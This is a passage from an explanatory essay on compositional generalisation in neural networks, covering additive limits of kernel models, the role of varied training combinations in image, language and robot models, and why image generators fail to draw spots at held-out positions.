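f₁(A) + f₂(C) > 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(F) > 0
f₁(A) + f₂(F) < 0 and f₁(D) + f₂(C) < 0

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(C) + f₂(F) is positive, but adding those in the second line shows that it is negative, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong. The same contradiction arises for exclusive or.

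This argument holds only if all four pairs are new, because a pair that occurred in training has its own term f₁₂. If fewer pairs are new, a sum may happen to have the right signs, but the model still cannot apply what it learned about A and B, and about B and C, to A and C.

*Transitive ordering* looks like nearly the same task, but a sum can solve it. The model learns that A > B and B > C, and has to conclude that A > C. It can do this by giving each item a rank and subtracting the second rank from the first. If training requires an output of 1 for A over B and for B over C, the ranks must fall by 1 at each step, so A over C gets an output of 2. The model reaches the correct conclusion without applying a rule of transitivity.

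A sum that gives the right answers helps only if training selects it. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, found that training does select it in transitive inference. The preference for small weights leads to transitive generalisation even when a fixed representation partly encodes pairs of items. The models also reproduced behavioural patterns long observed in animals and people.

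Cheng and Lippl extended this work to language models. They fine-tuned four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on questions about which of two sports teams would win. The training questions compared only neighbours in a hidden ranking of nine teams. The models generalised to teams further apart in the ranking. After full fine-tuning or training of the readout alone, they were more accurate when the gap was larger. People and animals show the same distance effect, which is expected if the output is a difference of ranks.

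Their main experiment adds an exception to the ranking. Teams 1 to 9 are in order, except that team 6 beats team 4, although 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6. For a kernel model, the formula for the outputs follows the same pattern as the general theorem:

new pair: r(first) − r(second)
training pair: m × (right answer) + (1 − m) × (r(first) − r(second))

The number *m* lies between 0 and 1. If the representation encodes pairs and training doesn't penalise large weights, *m* is 1, so the model reproduces every training answer, including the exception. Its answers to new pairs depend only on the ranks.

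Ranking teams 4, 5 and 6 level and the others in order would work well, but large ranks require large weights, so the model tends to keep the ranks near zero. It does this by letting the ranks rise from team 4 to team 6 and correcting the resulting errors with the pair terms. This lowers the ranks of the teams before the loop and raises the ranks of those after it. If the representation encodes pairs strongly enough, the model predicts that team 7 beats team 3.

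The fine-tuned language models showed similar weaknesses. They were broadly above chance on new pairs from the same side of the loop but inconsistent on pairs from opposite sides, where some scored below 50%. The language models aren't kernel models with exactly this structure, so the agreement supports only the theory's predictions about which comparisons go wrong. It also shows that a model can fail on a task that has an additive solution.

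### When the relevant feature depends on context

With three factors, the model can also use pairs of values that occurred in training, so it can solve some tasks that cannot be solved by assigning one number to each value. In *context dependence*, each input consists of a context and two features. The first feature determines the answer in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three in each of two categories. The test inputs pair feature values that never occurred together in training, although each value occurred in both contexts.

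Let d₁ and d₂ be the right answers (1 or −1, for the two categories) according to the first and second feature. Lippl and Stachenfeld give two functions that solve the task:

f₁₂(context, first feature) = d₁(first feature) in context 1, and 0 in context 2
f₁₃(context, second feature) = 0 in context 1, and d₂(second feature) in context 2

In each context, one function gives the right answer and the other gives zero, so their sum is always correct. Neither function requires the two features to have occurred together. Whether training finds this solution depends on the representational geometry and the training set, and some models learn a wrong rule instead.

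Changing the training set can make the same task unsolvable for the model. Suppose there are four context cues. Cues 1 and 2 both mean "use the first feature", and cues 3 and 4 both mean "use the second". In training, some feature values occur with cues 1 and 3 but never with cues 2 or 4. A person who had noticed that cues 1 and 2 mean the same thing could still respond correctly when those values appeared with cue 2.

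The kernel model has no terms that link the withheld feature values to cues 2 and 4. If two inputs share these values but one has cue 2 and the other has cue 4, their outputs differ only by the cue terms, so the difference is the same constant whatever the features are. But if the withheld values include both categories, the correct output under cue 2 is sometimes higher than under cue 4 and sometimes lower, so no constant can fit both cases. The rule is the same as in the solvable version, so whether a task is additive depends partly on which combinations the training set contains.

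### How far the result extends

The theorem requires a fixed representation, a readout trained by gradient descent starting from zero or by a similar method, and factors whose values are separate categories. It does not cover continuous factors such as position, since nearby positions usually resemble each other more than distant ones. It also assumes a fixed number of factors, which excludes sentences of varying length.

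Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the proof still works if similarity depends on which factors match, not just how many. Colour can then affect similarity more than shape does, as long as every pair of inputs that share only a colour is equally similar.

The theorem's assumption of exact structure is a more serious restriction, because real representations contain accidental resemblances. To study these, the researchers gave every value and every conjunction its own random vector and represented each input as the sum of the vectors for its parts. The theorem no longer holds for each model, but it holds for the average output over many random draws. The vector for an unseen conjunction is independent of everything in training, so its contribution is as likely to be positive as negative and averages to zero. In simulations with 100 such representations, some individual models were far from additive,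 but their average output was perfectly additive. On transitive equivalence, the models learned the training set but performed at chance on new pairs.

This extension covers only resemblances unrelated to the task. A pretrained model may represent related items as similar, which could let it judge new pairs correctly. Lippl and Stachenfeld would not count that as compositional generalisation, but the distinction may matter little to someone who wants a working system. The theorem is therefore a limit on what a fixed representation can do without relevant prior knowledge.

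Learned codes fall between exact compositional structure and none. Lippl and Stachenfeld examined 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained to disentangle dSprites images. They measured how far the similarities in each code departed from compositional structure, on a scale where 0 is an exact match and about 1 is no such structure. The models scored between 0.5 and 0.9, whereas the theory assumes 0. Even so, a conjunction-wise sum described the readouts' average outputs fairly well, and none of the models generalised systematically on transitive equivalence. The theory's more detailed predictions about how errors vary with the geometry did not hold for these codes. Its division of tasks into solvable and unsolvable thus seems more robust than its account of how well a model does on the solvable ones.

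Networks that learn features can overcome this limit, and Lippl and Stachenfeld found that some of them solve transitive equivalence. In *The role of mixed selectivity and representation learning for compositional generalization*, Lippl (2025) argues that success on an additive task such as transitive ordering is weak evidence that a brain or neural network has learned a new representation. A readout from a fixed representation can also succeed, so experiments that test for representation learning should use non-additive tasks.

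## The case that the variety of training combinations matters most

The kernel theory takes the representation as given, so it does not explain how a network learns a useful one. Uselis and colleagues looked at the training data instead. In their 2025 experiments, they trained image networks from scratch and varied the number of combinations separately from the number of images. Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones, while adding images of the same combinations did little. If this holds generally, no amount of extra data covering the same combinations will fix the failures on new ones.

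### An experiment that separates images from combinations

The experiments use two labelled factors with *n* values each, which gives a grid of *n*² cells. Each value occurs in exactly *k* training combinations, and the rest are used for testing. For example, with four colours and four shapes (*n* = 4) and *k* = 2, the training set pairs red with square and circle, blue with circle and triangle, green with triangle and star, and yellow with star and square. These 4 × 2 = 8 cells form a diagonal band across the grid of 16, leaving 8 for testing. In the earlier grid of three colours and three shapes, the six-cell training set had *k* = 2 and the three-cell set had *k* = 1.

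Each cell contains many images because unlabelled factors such as position and rotation also vary. For example, with 8 positions and 12 rotations, the 8 training cells contain 768 images. The researchers can therefore add images without adding combinations, or spread the same number of images over more combinations.

The main network was ResNet-50, a standard image network, with one linear readout for each labelled factor. Uselis and colleagues deliberately gave it favourable conditions. They included every value equally often in training and used only the hearts from dSprites, because hearts look different at every rotation. From each training run, they kept the version of the network that scored best on the test combinations, which is impossible in practice because the new combinations are unknown. These choices make the failures more convincing but also make the successes look somewhat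 better than they would be in use.

### More images of the same combinations

With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the combinations they had trained on. On new ones, accuracy at naming a coloured digit fell by about 78%, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This is probably because red always means "not a three" when training includes no red threes, so a network that uses colour as a clue to the digit will avoid answering "three" when shown a red one. In every dataset, accuracy fell much less for one factor. The smallest drop was 3%, for the orientation of abstract shapes in the FSprites dataset.

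The researchers then increased the number of images fourfold, up to 30,000 or 120,000 depending on the dataset. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60 to 80% lower than on the training combinations. However, this test used *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, so each colour occurred with only one shape. No number of such images could show which label referred to the colour and which to the shape.

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) describes the condition that such a training set violates. If each value is a point, and a line joins any two values that occur together in training, the lines must connect all the points into a single network. With *k* = 1, they form separate pairs: red and square, blue and circle, green and triangle.

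To see why this matters, suppose the right answer is a sum, f₁(colour) + f₂(shape). Adding 5 to f₁(red) and subtracting 5 from f₂(square) leaves the answer for a red square unchanged but raises the answer for a red circle by 5. Training on the three pairs cannot rule out this change. With *k* = 2, the lines form a single ring through all the values. Any change that preserves the training answers must then add the same amount to f₁ for every colour and subtract it from f₂ for every shape, so it cancels in every cell. Redhardt and colleagues prove a more general version by constructing different processes that produce identical training data when the values are not connected.

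The fourfold increase is therefore weak evidence about quantity, but two other results do not have this problem. Uselis and colleagues repeated the test on MPI3D with *k* = 2, and more images again did not help. They also trained a transformer, another common type of network, on FSprites with 13 of the 14 possible combinations for each value. Doubling the number of images from 60,000 to 120,000 lowered its accuracy on new combinations from 66.0% to 57.3%.

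### More combinations from the same number of images

Adding combinations had a much larger effect. With 60,000 training images of coloured digits in both cases, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on new combinations when each value occurred in 4 of its 10 possible combinations, and 95.1% when each occurred in 8. The transformer scored 71.0% and 94.5%, so the result holds for more than one type of network.

Adding values also improved accuracy. In one set of experiments, *n* increased while *k* stayed one below it, so the share of the grid used in training also rose, from 67% at *n* = 3 to 90% at *n* = 10. That larger share could have explained the improvement, but accuracy also improved when *n* increased and *k* stayed the same, which reduced the share of the grid used in training.

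Image generators show a similar pattern. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise, to draw a given shape in a given colour. With the total fixed at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, spreading the images over more shape-colour combinations raised accuracy on new combinations. Adding images without adding combinations brought no consistent gain. In another test with about 15,000 images, accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more.

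Shape and number did not follow this pattern. When the models had to draw a given number of a given shape, accuracy on new combinations was still only 10.0% for shape and 46.4% for number, even with 75% of the grid in training. Most of these images contained touching objects, which the scoring program counted as one. The models evidently did not learn to keep objects apart from seeing more variety in shape and number.

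In language, variety can mean the number of ways to build a phrase. Earlier studies found that small transformers could use a familiar word in a new position but couldn't do the same with a familiar phrase structure. For instance, the COGS dataset trains models on sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate", where the longer noun phrase is the object, and tests them on sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where such a phrase is the subject. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, attribute the failure to the training data, which contain many words but few kinds of structure. When they varied the diversity of words and of structures, both correlated equally well with success. Adding other ways to build noun phrases to the training data also improved results on the COGS test.

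### From decodable factors to linear factorisation

To see what more combinations change inside a network, Uselis and colleagues examined the vectors that ResNet-50 produces just before its readouts. They measured three things:

- **Decodability:** how accurately a new linear readout can name the factor values when it trains on examples of every combination, including the ones that the network itself never saw.
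- **Linear factorisation:** how closely the vector for a red square matches the sum of one vector for red and one for square. The researchers estimate the vector for red by averaging over all red images and subtracting the overall average. They score the match with R².
- **Orthogonality:** how close the colour vectors are to being perpendicular to the shape vectors. A cosine of 0 means exactly perpendicular.

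They describe three phases as the share of combinations in training, *k*/*n*, increases:

| Combinations in training | Decodability | Accuracy on new combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | No clear factor structure |
| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Linear factorisation begins to appear |
| 75–100% | 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 |

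These thresholds come from the paper's main text. Its summary box starts the second phase at 10% instead of 25% and gives a cosine below 0.2 for the third.

In the first phase, the networks learn *spurious features*, which predict the labels in training without properly capturing either factor. In the second, both factors are decodable, but the network still often gets new combinations wrong. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents three training combinations by these pairs of numbers:

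blue circle = (0, 0)
blue square = (0, 2)
red circle = (2, 0)

A linear readout trained to classify colour from these points puts the boundary between blue and red where the first number is 1. If the geometry is additive, the vector for a red square is (2, 2), and the readout correctly classifies it as red. But if the network represents a red square as (0.8, 2), the readout classifies it as blue. Colour is still decodable, because a readout trained on all four points can move the boundary to 0.4 and get every colour right, but it needs an example of a red square to learn where the boundary belongs.

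Even if a feature can be decoded from a representation, a readout trained on only some combinations may still fail on the others. With linear factorisation, the difference between red and blue is the same for every shape, so what the readout learns about colour from circles also applies to squares.

The thresholds are probably not general. In the datasets with 10 or 14 values per factor, training on at most 10% of the grid means *k* = 1, so the first phase there partly reflects data that do not separate the two labels. Sethi and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of combinations per value matters more than the share of the grid. Training on a quarter of the grid paired each shape with two colours when there were eight colours in total and with four when there were sixteen, and accuracy was higher with sixteen.

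The networks also needed many more combinations than are necessary in principle. If the answer is a sum of one number for each value, 19 suitably chosen cells determine the whole 10 × 10 grid, because each cell links two of the 20 values and 19 links are enough to connect them all. Uselis and colleagues prove the related result that two combinations per value are enough for a linear readout if the representation is already perfectly factorised. A network trained from scratch also has to learn the representation, which may explain why ResNet-50 needed most of the grid.

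### Covering every pair in robot training

Choosing the right combinations is especially valuable in robotics, where someone usually has to demonstrate each task. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024), a real robot succeeded in 77.5% of attempts in new environments after training on data collected in deliberately varied surroundings, compared with 2.5% without that variation. This result shows that some variety is essential, but it doesn't establish how much is enough.

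Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that question in simulation in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*. Their robot picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible tasks. The researchers compared training sets with different numbers of tasks but the same total number of demonstrations.

Four tasks are enough to include every object, container and button once, but a robot trained on such a set almost always failed on the other tasks. Success on new tasks rose from 0.8% with 4 training tasks to 24% with 8 and 82% with 16. The error on the training tasks hardly changed, so it could not be used to predict the failures.

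A set of 16 tasks can also include every *pair* of values. A smaller version, with two objects, two containers and two buttons, shows how. Four of the eight possible tasks cover all twelve pairs exactly once:

| Training task | Object and container | Object and button | Container and button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, bowl, red | Cube–bowl | Cube–red | Bowl–red |
| Cube, box, blue | Cube–box | Cube–blue | Box–blue |
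| Can, bowl, blue | Can–bowl | Can–blue | Bowl–blue |
| Can, box, red | Can–box | Can–red | Box–red |

The task "cube, bowl, blue" is not in the table, but all three of its pairs are. If training included only "cube, bowl, red" and "can, box, blue", every value would still occur, but the new task would share just one pair with training.

The full experiment has 48 pairs, and each task contains three, so covering them all takes at least 16 tasks. A robot trained on 16 tasks that covered every pair succeeded in 78.2% of attempts on the 48 new tasks, compared with 78.6% overall for a robot trained on all 64 tasks. Across other training sets of equal size, the robot also tended to do better on new tasks when training had included more of their pairs.

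This result fits Lippl and Stachenfeld's theorem, because covering every pair gives a kernel model all the terms it needs for a task that depends on at most two factors at a time. The robot's network is not a kernel model, so the match is only suggestive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may depend on more than pairs. When a task is a sequence of functions, the position of each function may matter too.

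When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set outperformed the full set of 64 because it provided more demonstrations of each task. Once training covered every pair, repetition apparently helped more than further combinations.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the robot failed because it lacked the necessary skills. After training on four tasks that shared no values, it succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on the other 60. Further training with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks raised this to 54.7%, much higher than training from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations. They conclude that the robot had already learned the skills but could not select the right ones from a new instruction. This seems plausible, but the further training included the 60 tasks, so the 54.7% does not measure success on unseen combinations.

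The pairs that matter depend on the task. In another experiment, the robot had to put two objects in different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The right place for the first object therefore depended on the instruction for the second. The researchers kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairs of first object and second container from 12 to 4. The robot then succeeded less often on new tasks and more often put both objects in the same container.

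These experiments don't show how well the method works outside simulation with generated demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues trained the robot on human demonstrations of 9 of the 27 tasks, it succeeded in about 12% of attempts on those tasks and 13% on the new ones. The similar rates are little evidence of generalisation, because the robot failed in most attempts on both sets of tasks.

Covering every pair also doesn't account for how easily a robot learns each factor. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Up Strategically* that most of the pretrained robot models they tested relied heavily on colour words and neglected size, so they collected extra combinations for the neglected factors. When five factors varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way outperformed 800 chosen by the other methods. But when only the verb and the size varied, random selection did better, with 68% success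 against 51%.

### Whether variety works by changing the geometry

The geometry-first and data-first views are compatible if varied training data produce a useful geometry, which then makes generalisation possible. The three phases fit this account, since linear factorisation and accuracy on new combinations increased together. Redhardt and colleagues found a similar relation in networks that learned to combine several simple functions into one task. When the researchers withheld fewer tasks from training, the networks did better on the withheld tasks, and linear readouts recovered the parts of each task more accurately from the networks' internal activity.

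However, both studies changed the training data and then measured geometry and accuracy, so they do not show that the geometry caused the success. Uselis and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that, under certain assumptions about training, generalisation requires this geometry.

Variety must also have some effect besides changing the representation. When training on the colour and shape grid shrank from six cells to three, the multi-hot code stayed the same, but the readout stopped giving the right answers. Uselis and colleagues found that even with frozen encoders such as CLIP and DINO, training the readout on more combinations improved its accuracy on new ones. In these cases, the extra combinations help to determine the readout.

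Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, directly compared the effects of variety and built-in structure. Their networks answered questions about scenes with several objects, using input either from DINOv2, a standard image encoder, or from an object-centric version of it that represents each object by its own vector. Every training set had 40,000 images, but these contained 80%, 40% or 20% of the possible kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new kinds of object in CLEVRTex, one of three datasets.

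| Kinds of object in training | Small network, standard | Small network, object-centric | Large network, standard | Large network, object-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Reducing the variety of training combinations from 80% to 20% lowered performance by 19.5 to 30.0 percentage points. Changing the type of representation made a difference of at most 12.3 points, and with the larger network the standard encoder was better at the highest variety. Even a network that received the true properties of every object as separate, accurate inputs needed varied training data. Its performance on new kinds of object fell from almost 100% to no more than about 80% when the training data was less varied.

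Nearly all the models did as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied set as with 40,000 from the middle one. But quantity still mattered, because on another dataset variety made little difference until there were more than about 8,000 images. A network apparently needs enough examples to learn the basic task before it can benefit from more combinations.

The size of each effect also depends on which alternatives a study compares. In Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment with two sprites, the model failed until it was given separate renderers and a fixed combining step, with the same training images. Wang and colleagues likewise tested a robot that received only the instruction for its current step and a perfect signal of when each step began. It generalised well from few tasks when the steps were independent. But it could not reliably put two objects in different containers, because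 it did not know the second container when it placed the first object, and no amount of variety in training could supply that information.

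## Why supplying separate factors can still fail in an image generator

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) give an image generator two separate inputs, a horizontal position x and a vertical position y, and it has to draw one bright spot at that point. The inputs are already disentangled and contain everything the generator needs. It still could not draw a spot at every combination of x and y, so imperfect disentangling is probably not the only reason learned codes fail. The generator's wrong drawings suggest why it failed.

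### One spot on a blank picture

The picture is a grid of 28 × 28 grey pixels, with a spot that is strongest at its centre and fades along a bell curve. Liang and colleagues trained the generator on spots everywhere except in a central square. Each x in that square also occurs in training with the spot near the top or bottom of the picture, and each y occurs with the spot near the left or right. The held-out positions are therefore new combinations of familiar values. The training positions form a ring that links all these values, so the data do not have the defect of the three-cell training set on the colour and shape grid.

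The researchers tried four codes for a position:

- a one-hot list for x and another for y
- a "local bump" code, where each list has a peak at the right place and smaller numbers on either side
- a positional encoding, similar to those that language models use for word order
- the plain numbers x and y

In every code, x and y have separate inputs. The main generator was a four-layer convolutional network with about 315,000 weights. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture. A fully connected network of similar size gave similar results.

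All four codes failed in the held-out square. The network could generalise further beyond the edge of the training region with some codes than with others, but it often drew several spots instead of one. The extra spots tended to be in the correct column or row.

Liu, Lehman and colleagues (2018), in *An Intriguing Failing of Convolutional Neural Networks and the CoordConv Solution*, had already found a similar weakness. They gave convolutional networks the coordinates of a pixel and trained them to highlight it. When the test pixels were scattered at random among the training pixels, the best network reached 86% accuracy. When the test pixels filled one quadrant of the picture, accuracy was almost zero. Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, repeated the bright-spot experiment and also found large errors in the held-out square. The more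 layers their convolutional network had, the larger these errors were relative to the errors on training positions.

### A superposition of remembered images

To find out where the extra spots came from, Liang and colleagues fed the network two artificial inputs. One combined the x code of a new position with the average of all the y codes from training. The other combined the y code of that position with the average of all the x codes. The sum of the two pictures closely matched what the network drew for the new position. In effect, the network was adding what it had learned to draw for this x to what it had learned to draw for this y.

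A comparison with the training pictures supports this reading. If the network drew a small spot correctly in the middle of the square, the spot would hardly overlap with any training picture. The pictures it actually drew overlapped with training pictures that had the same x or the same y, even if the spots in them were far away. Liang and colleagues describe the pattern with this formula:

overlap = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

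Here κₓ is 1 if two positions have the same x and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ does the same for y. The result is 1 if either coordinate matches. For small spots drawn correctly, the overlap would be κₓκᵧ, which is 1 only if both match.

The same thing can happen with a single factor. Liang and colleagues trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the 4s at 160 and 200 degrees.

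### Why adding two pieces gives a cross

A bell-shaped spot is the product of a vertical stripe and a horizontal stripe. Its brightness at column *i* and row *j* is

e^(−(i − x)²/c) × e^(−(j − y)²/c)

where *c* sets the width. The first part depends only on x and the second only on y, so the task does break down into separate factors. But the two parts have to be multiplied, and adding them produces a different picture. With sharp-edged stripes, the values are:

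| Pixels | Vertical stripe | Horizontal stripe | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the stripes meet | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of the vertical stripe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest of the horizontal stripe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Everywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is a cross and the product is a spot. Once a network has learned how, it can easily turn the cross into a spot by subtracting 1 from every pixel and replacing negative results with zero.

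A kernel model shows what happens without that step. Take a picture of 3 × 3 pixels, with a spot that fills one pixel, and use the mixed code from the earlier examples (with *b* = 1) for the column and row. A linear readout for each pixel, trained on the eight outer positions, reproduces all eight training pictures perfectly. For the middle position, it draws this:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
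| Top | −0.13 | 0.31 | −0.13 |
| Middle | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Bottom | −0.13 | 0.31 | −0.13 |

The model has drawn four faint spots in the right row and column and left the correct pixel dark. This picture is a weighted sum of the eight training pictures. The four that share a row or column with the middle position each have a weight of 0.31, and the other four each have −0.13. The middle pixel is dark in every training picture, so no weighted sum of them can light it.

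This is the additive limit that Lippl and Stachenfeld proved for kernel models, applied to each pixel. For a new position, a pixel's brightness must be f₁(x) + f₂(y). Suppose the held-out square contains the columns *a* and *b* and the rows *c* and *d*. The pixel at (*a*, *c*) should have brightness 1 for a spot at (*a*, *c*) and 0 for spots at the other three positions. These values violate the equation for additive tasks, f(a, c) + f(b, d) = f(a, d) + f(b, c), because the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Therefore, no choice of f₁ and f₂ gives this pixel the correct brightness for all four spots.

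The additive limit accounts for the form of the errors in the networks that Liang and colleagues trained, but it does not prove that these networks had to make them. The theorem assumes a fixed internal representation, whereas the networks' representations change during training. The theorem also excludes similarity between nearby positions, which three of the four codes introduce.

### How later layers mix the factors again

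The inputs were separate, so if x and y became mixed, this must have happened inside the network. Liang and colleagues tracked this in several ways. They fitted linear probes, which are readouts trained on the activity of a single layer, to measure how well each layer still represented x and y. They also measured how a layer responds to small movements of the spot. Moving the requested position slightly to the right changes each unit in the layer by some amount, and these amounts form a vector Jₓ. Moving it slightly down gives another vector, Jᵧ. The factorisation score compares the two:

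score = 1 − |Jₓ·Jᵧ| / (Jₓ·Jₓ + Jᵧ·Jᵧ)

The score is 1 if the vectors are perpendicular and falls to 0.5 if they are identical. In a layer with two units, for example, Jₓ = (1, 0) and Jᵧ = (0, 1) give a score of 1, while Jₓ = (1, 0) and Jᵧ = (1, 1) give 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

In the standard generators, separation declined from layer to layer. The task does not require this decline. A correct picture of a round spot would also score 1, because moving the spot sideways and moving it down change the pixels in perpendicular ways. The mixing may come from the ReLU function, which also mixed colour and shape slightly in the earlier example of a very wide random layer. Liang and colleagues point out that a ReLU can discard information as well, in which case later layers can't separate the factors again.

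Another measure was the area of the parallelogram formed by Jₓ and Jᵧ, which indicates how much a layer stretches or shrinks a small patch of positions. The convolutional networks distorted the held-out square, and the fully connected networks distorted it in the opposite way, but both failed. The network that drew the rotated 4 also failed, although its internal representation stayed smooth. Distortion therefore doesn't seem to be a general cause of the failure. Mixing and failure occur together in the measurements, but an experiment that prevents the mixing is better evidence that it matters.

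### Giving each factor its own picture

In one such experiment, Liang and colleagues changed the network so that each value of x and each value of y had its own 28 × 28 grid of learned numbers, the same size as the picture. This turns the code for x = 14 into a kind of image before the network combines it with the code for y.

This design still failed without further constraints, so the researchers added two penalties. They wrote each grid as a sum of simple patterns, each made by multiplying one number per row by one number per column:

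W(i, j) = λ₁v₁(i)u₁(j) + λ₂v₂(i)u₂(j) + …

An *entropy penalty* favours grids in which a few of these patterns have most of the strength, which is what "low rank" means here. A *variance penalty* discourages the row numbers v and the column numbers u from varying much. It penalises isolated spots more than vertical stripes, because a spot needs a peak in both v and u, while a stripe has the same brightness in every row and so needs a peak only in u.

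With both penalties, the grids developed stripes, and the network could draw spots in the held-out region. It could also do this when the held-out region was the top-right corner, which is a harder test because training positions no longer surround the region.

Liang and colleagues then tested the network with no penalty, with each penalty alone, and with both. With no penalty, it had the lowest error on training positions and the highest on new ones. The entropy penalty alone helped only slightly. The variance penalty alone greatly reduced the error on new positions but increased it on training positions. Using both penalties gave the best results on new positions and kept the training error low. All four versions used the same separate grids, so the differences in error came from the penalties.

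Two older designs also bring the position code and the picture together. Liu and colleagues proposed one of them, CoordConv, which did well in one of Schott and colleagues' tests. Its extra coordinate inputs let the network compare each pixel's position with the requested one, using the same weights everywhere, so what it learns in three quarters of the picture also applies to the fourth. CoordConv scored 100% on the held-out quarter with about 7,500 weights, while ordinary convolutional networks failed there even with many times that number.

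In *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019) applied a similar idea to autoencoders. Their decoder copies the whole code to every pixel and appends the pixel's coordinates. They trained it on circles everywhere except in a central region. When they encoded circles from that region, the codes continued the regular pattern of the codes for surrounding positions almost perfectly. With a standard decoder, the codes were badly entangled. A decoder that can easily use separate factors may therefore also help the encoder find them.

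Since a spot is the product of an x part and a y part, one alternative is a decoder that always multiplies the two. Pokel and Grewe tested such a decoder and found that it generalised more predictably than a convolutional network but drew less accurate pictures overall. Their own design, the Vector Network, had low errors on both training and new positions. For each input, it assembles its weights from a library of small reusable components, each the product of two vectors. Finding the right components takes many steps, so the Vector Network runs much more slowly than an ordinary network.

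### Training on stripes

The other remedy that Liang and colleagues tested keeps the network and its separate codes for x and y, but adds pictures of single stripes to the training data. A vertical stripe shows what x does on its own, and a horizontal stripe shows what y does. For each stripe, the researchers set the unused coordinate to −1. A picture of N × N pixels needs only 2N stripes, one for each column and each row.

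After training on stripes alone, the network drew crosses in the held-out corner, although no training picture had contained more than one stripe. It had learned to combine x and y by adding them. A network can't learn to multiply from stripes alone, because each stripe shows only one factor. When the researchers added some spots from outside the corner to the training data, the network learned to draw single spots inside it as well. Units in its early layers responded to stripes, and units in later layers responded to the place where two stripes meet. These match the two steps in the table of stripes, first adding and then keeping only the overlap. The network learned the combining step from examples, whereas the researchers supplied it in Wiedemer and colleagues' experiment with two sprites.

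Stripes also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. Liang and colleagues measured how many pictures the network needed to get the position right 90% of the time:

| Training pictures | Number needed for a picture N pixels wide |
|---|---|
| Spots only | Grows roughly as N³ |
| Stripes only | Grows in proportion to N |
| Stripes and spots | About 2N stripes and 7N spots |

Doubling the picture's width multiplies the number of training pictures needed by about eight with spots alone, but only by two with stripes. For a picture 28 pixels wide, the mixed set has about 250 pictures. The result for stripes alone is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers judged position by the strongest pixel, so a cross counts as correct if its arms meet in the right place.

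The exact growth rates probably depend on the model and the test. *How Diffusion Models Learn to Factorize and Compose* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports similar experiments with diffusion models. The number of pictures needed to reach 60% accuracy grew as N² with spots alone and in proportion to N when the training set included stripes. When trained on stripes alone, the diffusion model usually drew just one of the two stripes, so it needed some combined examples even to learn to add them.

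These results support the data-first view, since the same network with the same separate codes failed on one training set and succeeded on another. But they differ from the earlier evidence on variety, because the stripes show the effect of each factor separately and add no new combinations of x and y. The stripes also light up pixels in the held-out region that training on spots had left dark, which may account for part of the benefit. This isn't essential, though, because the network with the low-rank penalties succeeded without it.

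Liang and colleagues conclude that factors need to be separate in the output space, not only in an abstract code. Both of their remedies fit this conclusion, as do CoordConv and the Spatial Broadcast decoder. All four also depend on knowing something about the output. A stripe can show a horizontal position without a vertical one, but no comparable picture can show a shape without a size, or a colour that belongs to no object or surface. Liang and colleagues do not claim that their remedies work everywhere, and they cite Montero and colleagues' finding that factors which interact are harder to recombine.

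They tested the remedies only on this synthetic task, with networks much smaller than practical image generators. Other choices may also matter in larger systems. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) compares several types of image generator that receive each factor's value as a separate label. It finds that the training objective is an important influence and that continuous objectives favour generalisation to new combinations.

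## How partly mixed representations weaken correct answers

The additive limit prevents kernel models from solving some tasks, and even on the tasks they can solve, their answers can be too weak. With the mixed code on the colour and shape grid, the output for the held-out red square was 0.6 instead of 1, although picking out red things is an additive task. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this effect a *memorisation leak*, because the model ties part of what it learns to whole training examples. For some tasks they derived the exact size of the reduction, which depends on both the geometry of the representation and the training set.

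### Measuring how mixed a representation is

*Salience* measures how much each value or conjunction contributes to the similarity between inputs. A conjunction's contribution is the similarity of two inputs that share exactly its values, minus whatever its smaller parts already account for. Dividing each contribution by the total makes the saliences add up to 1.

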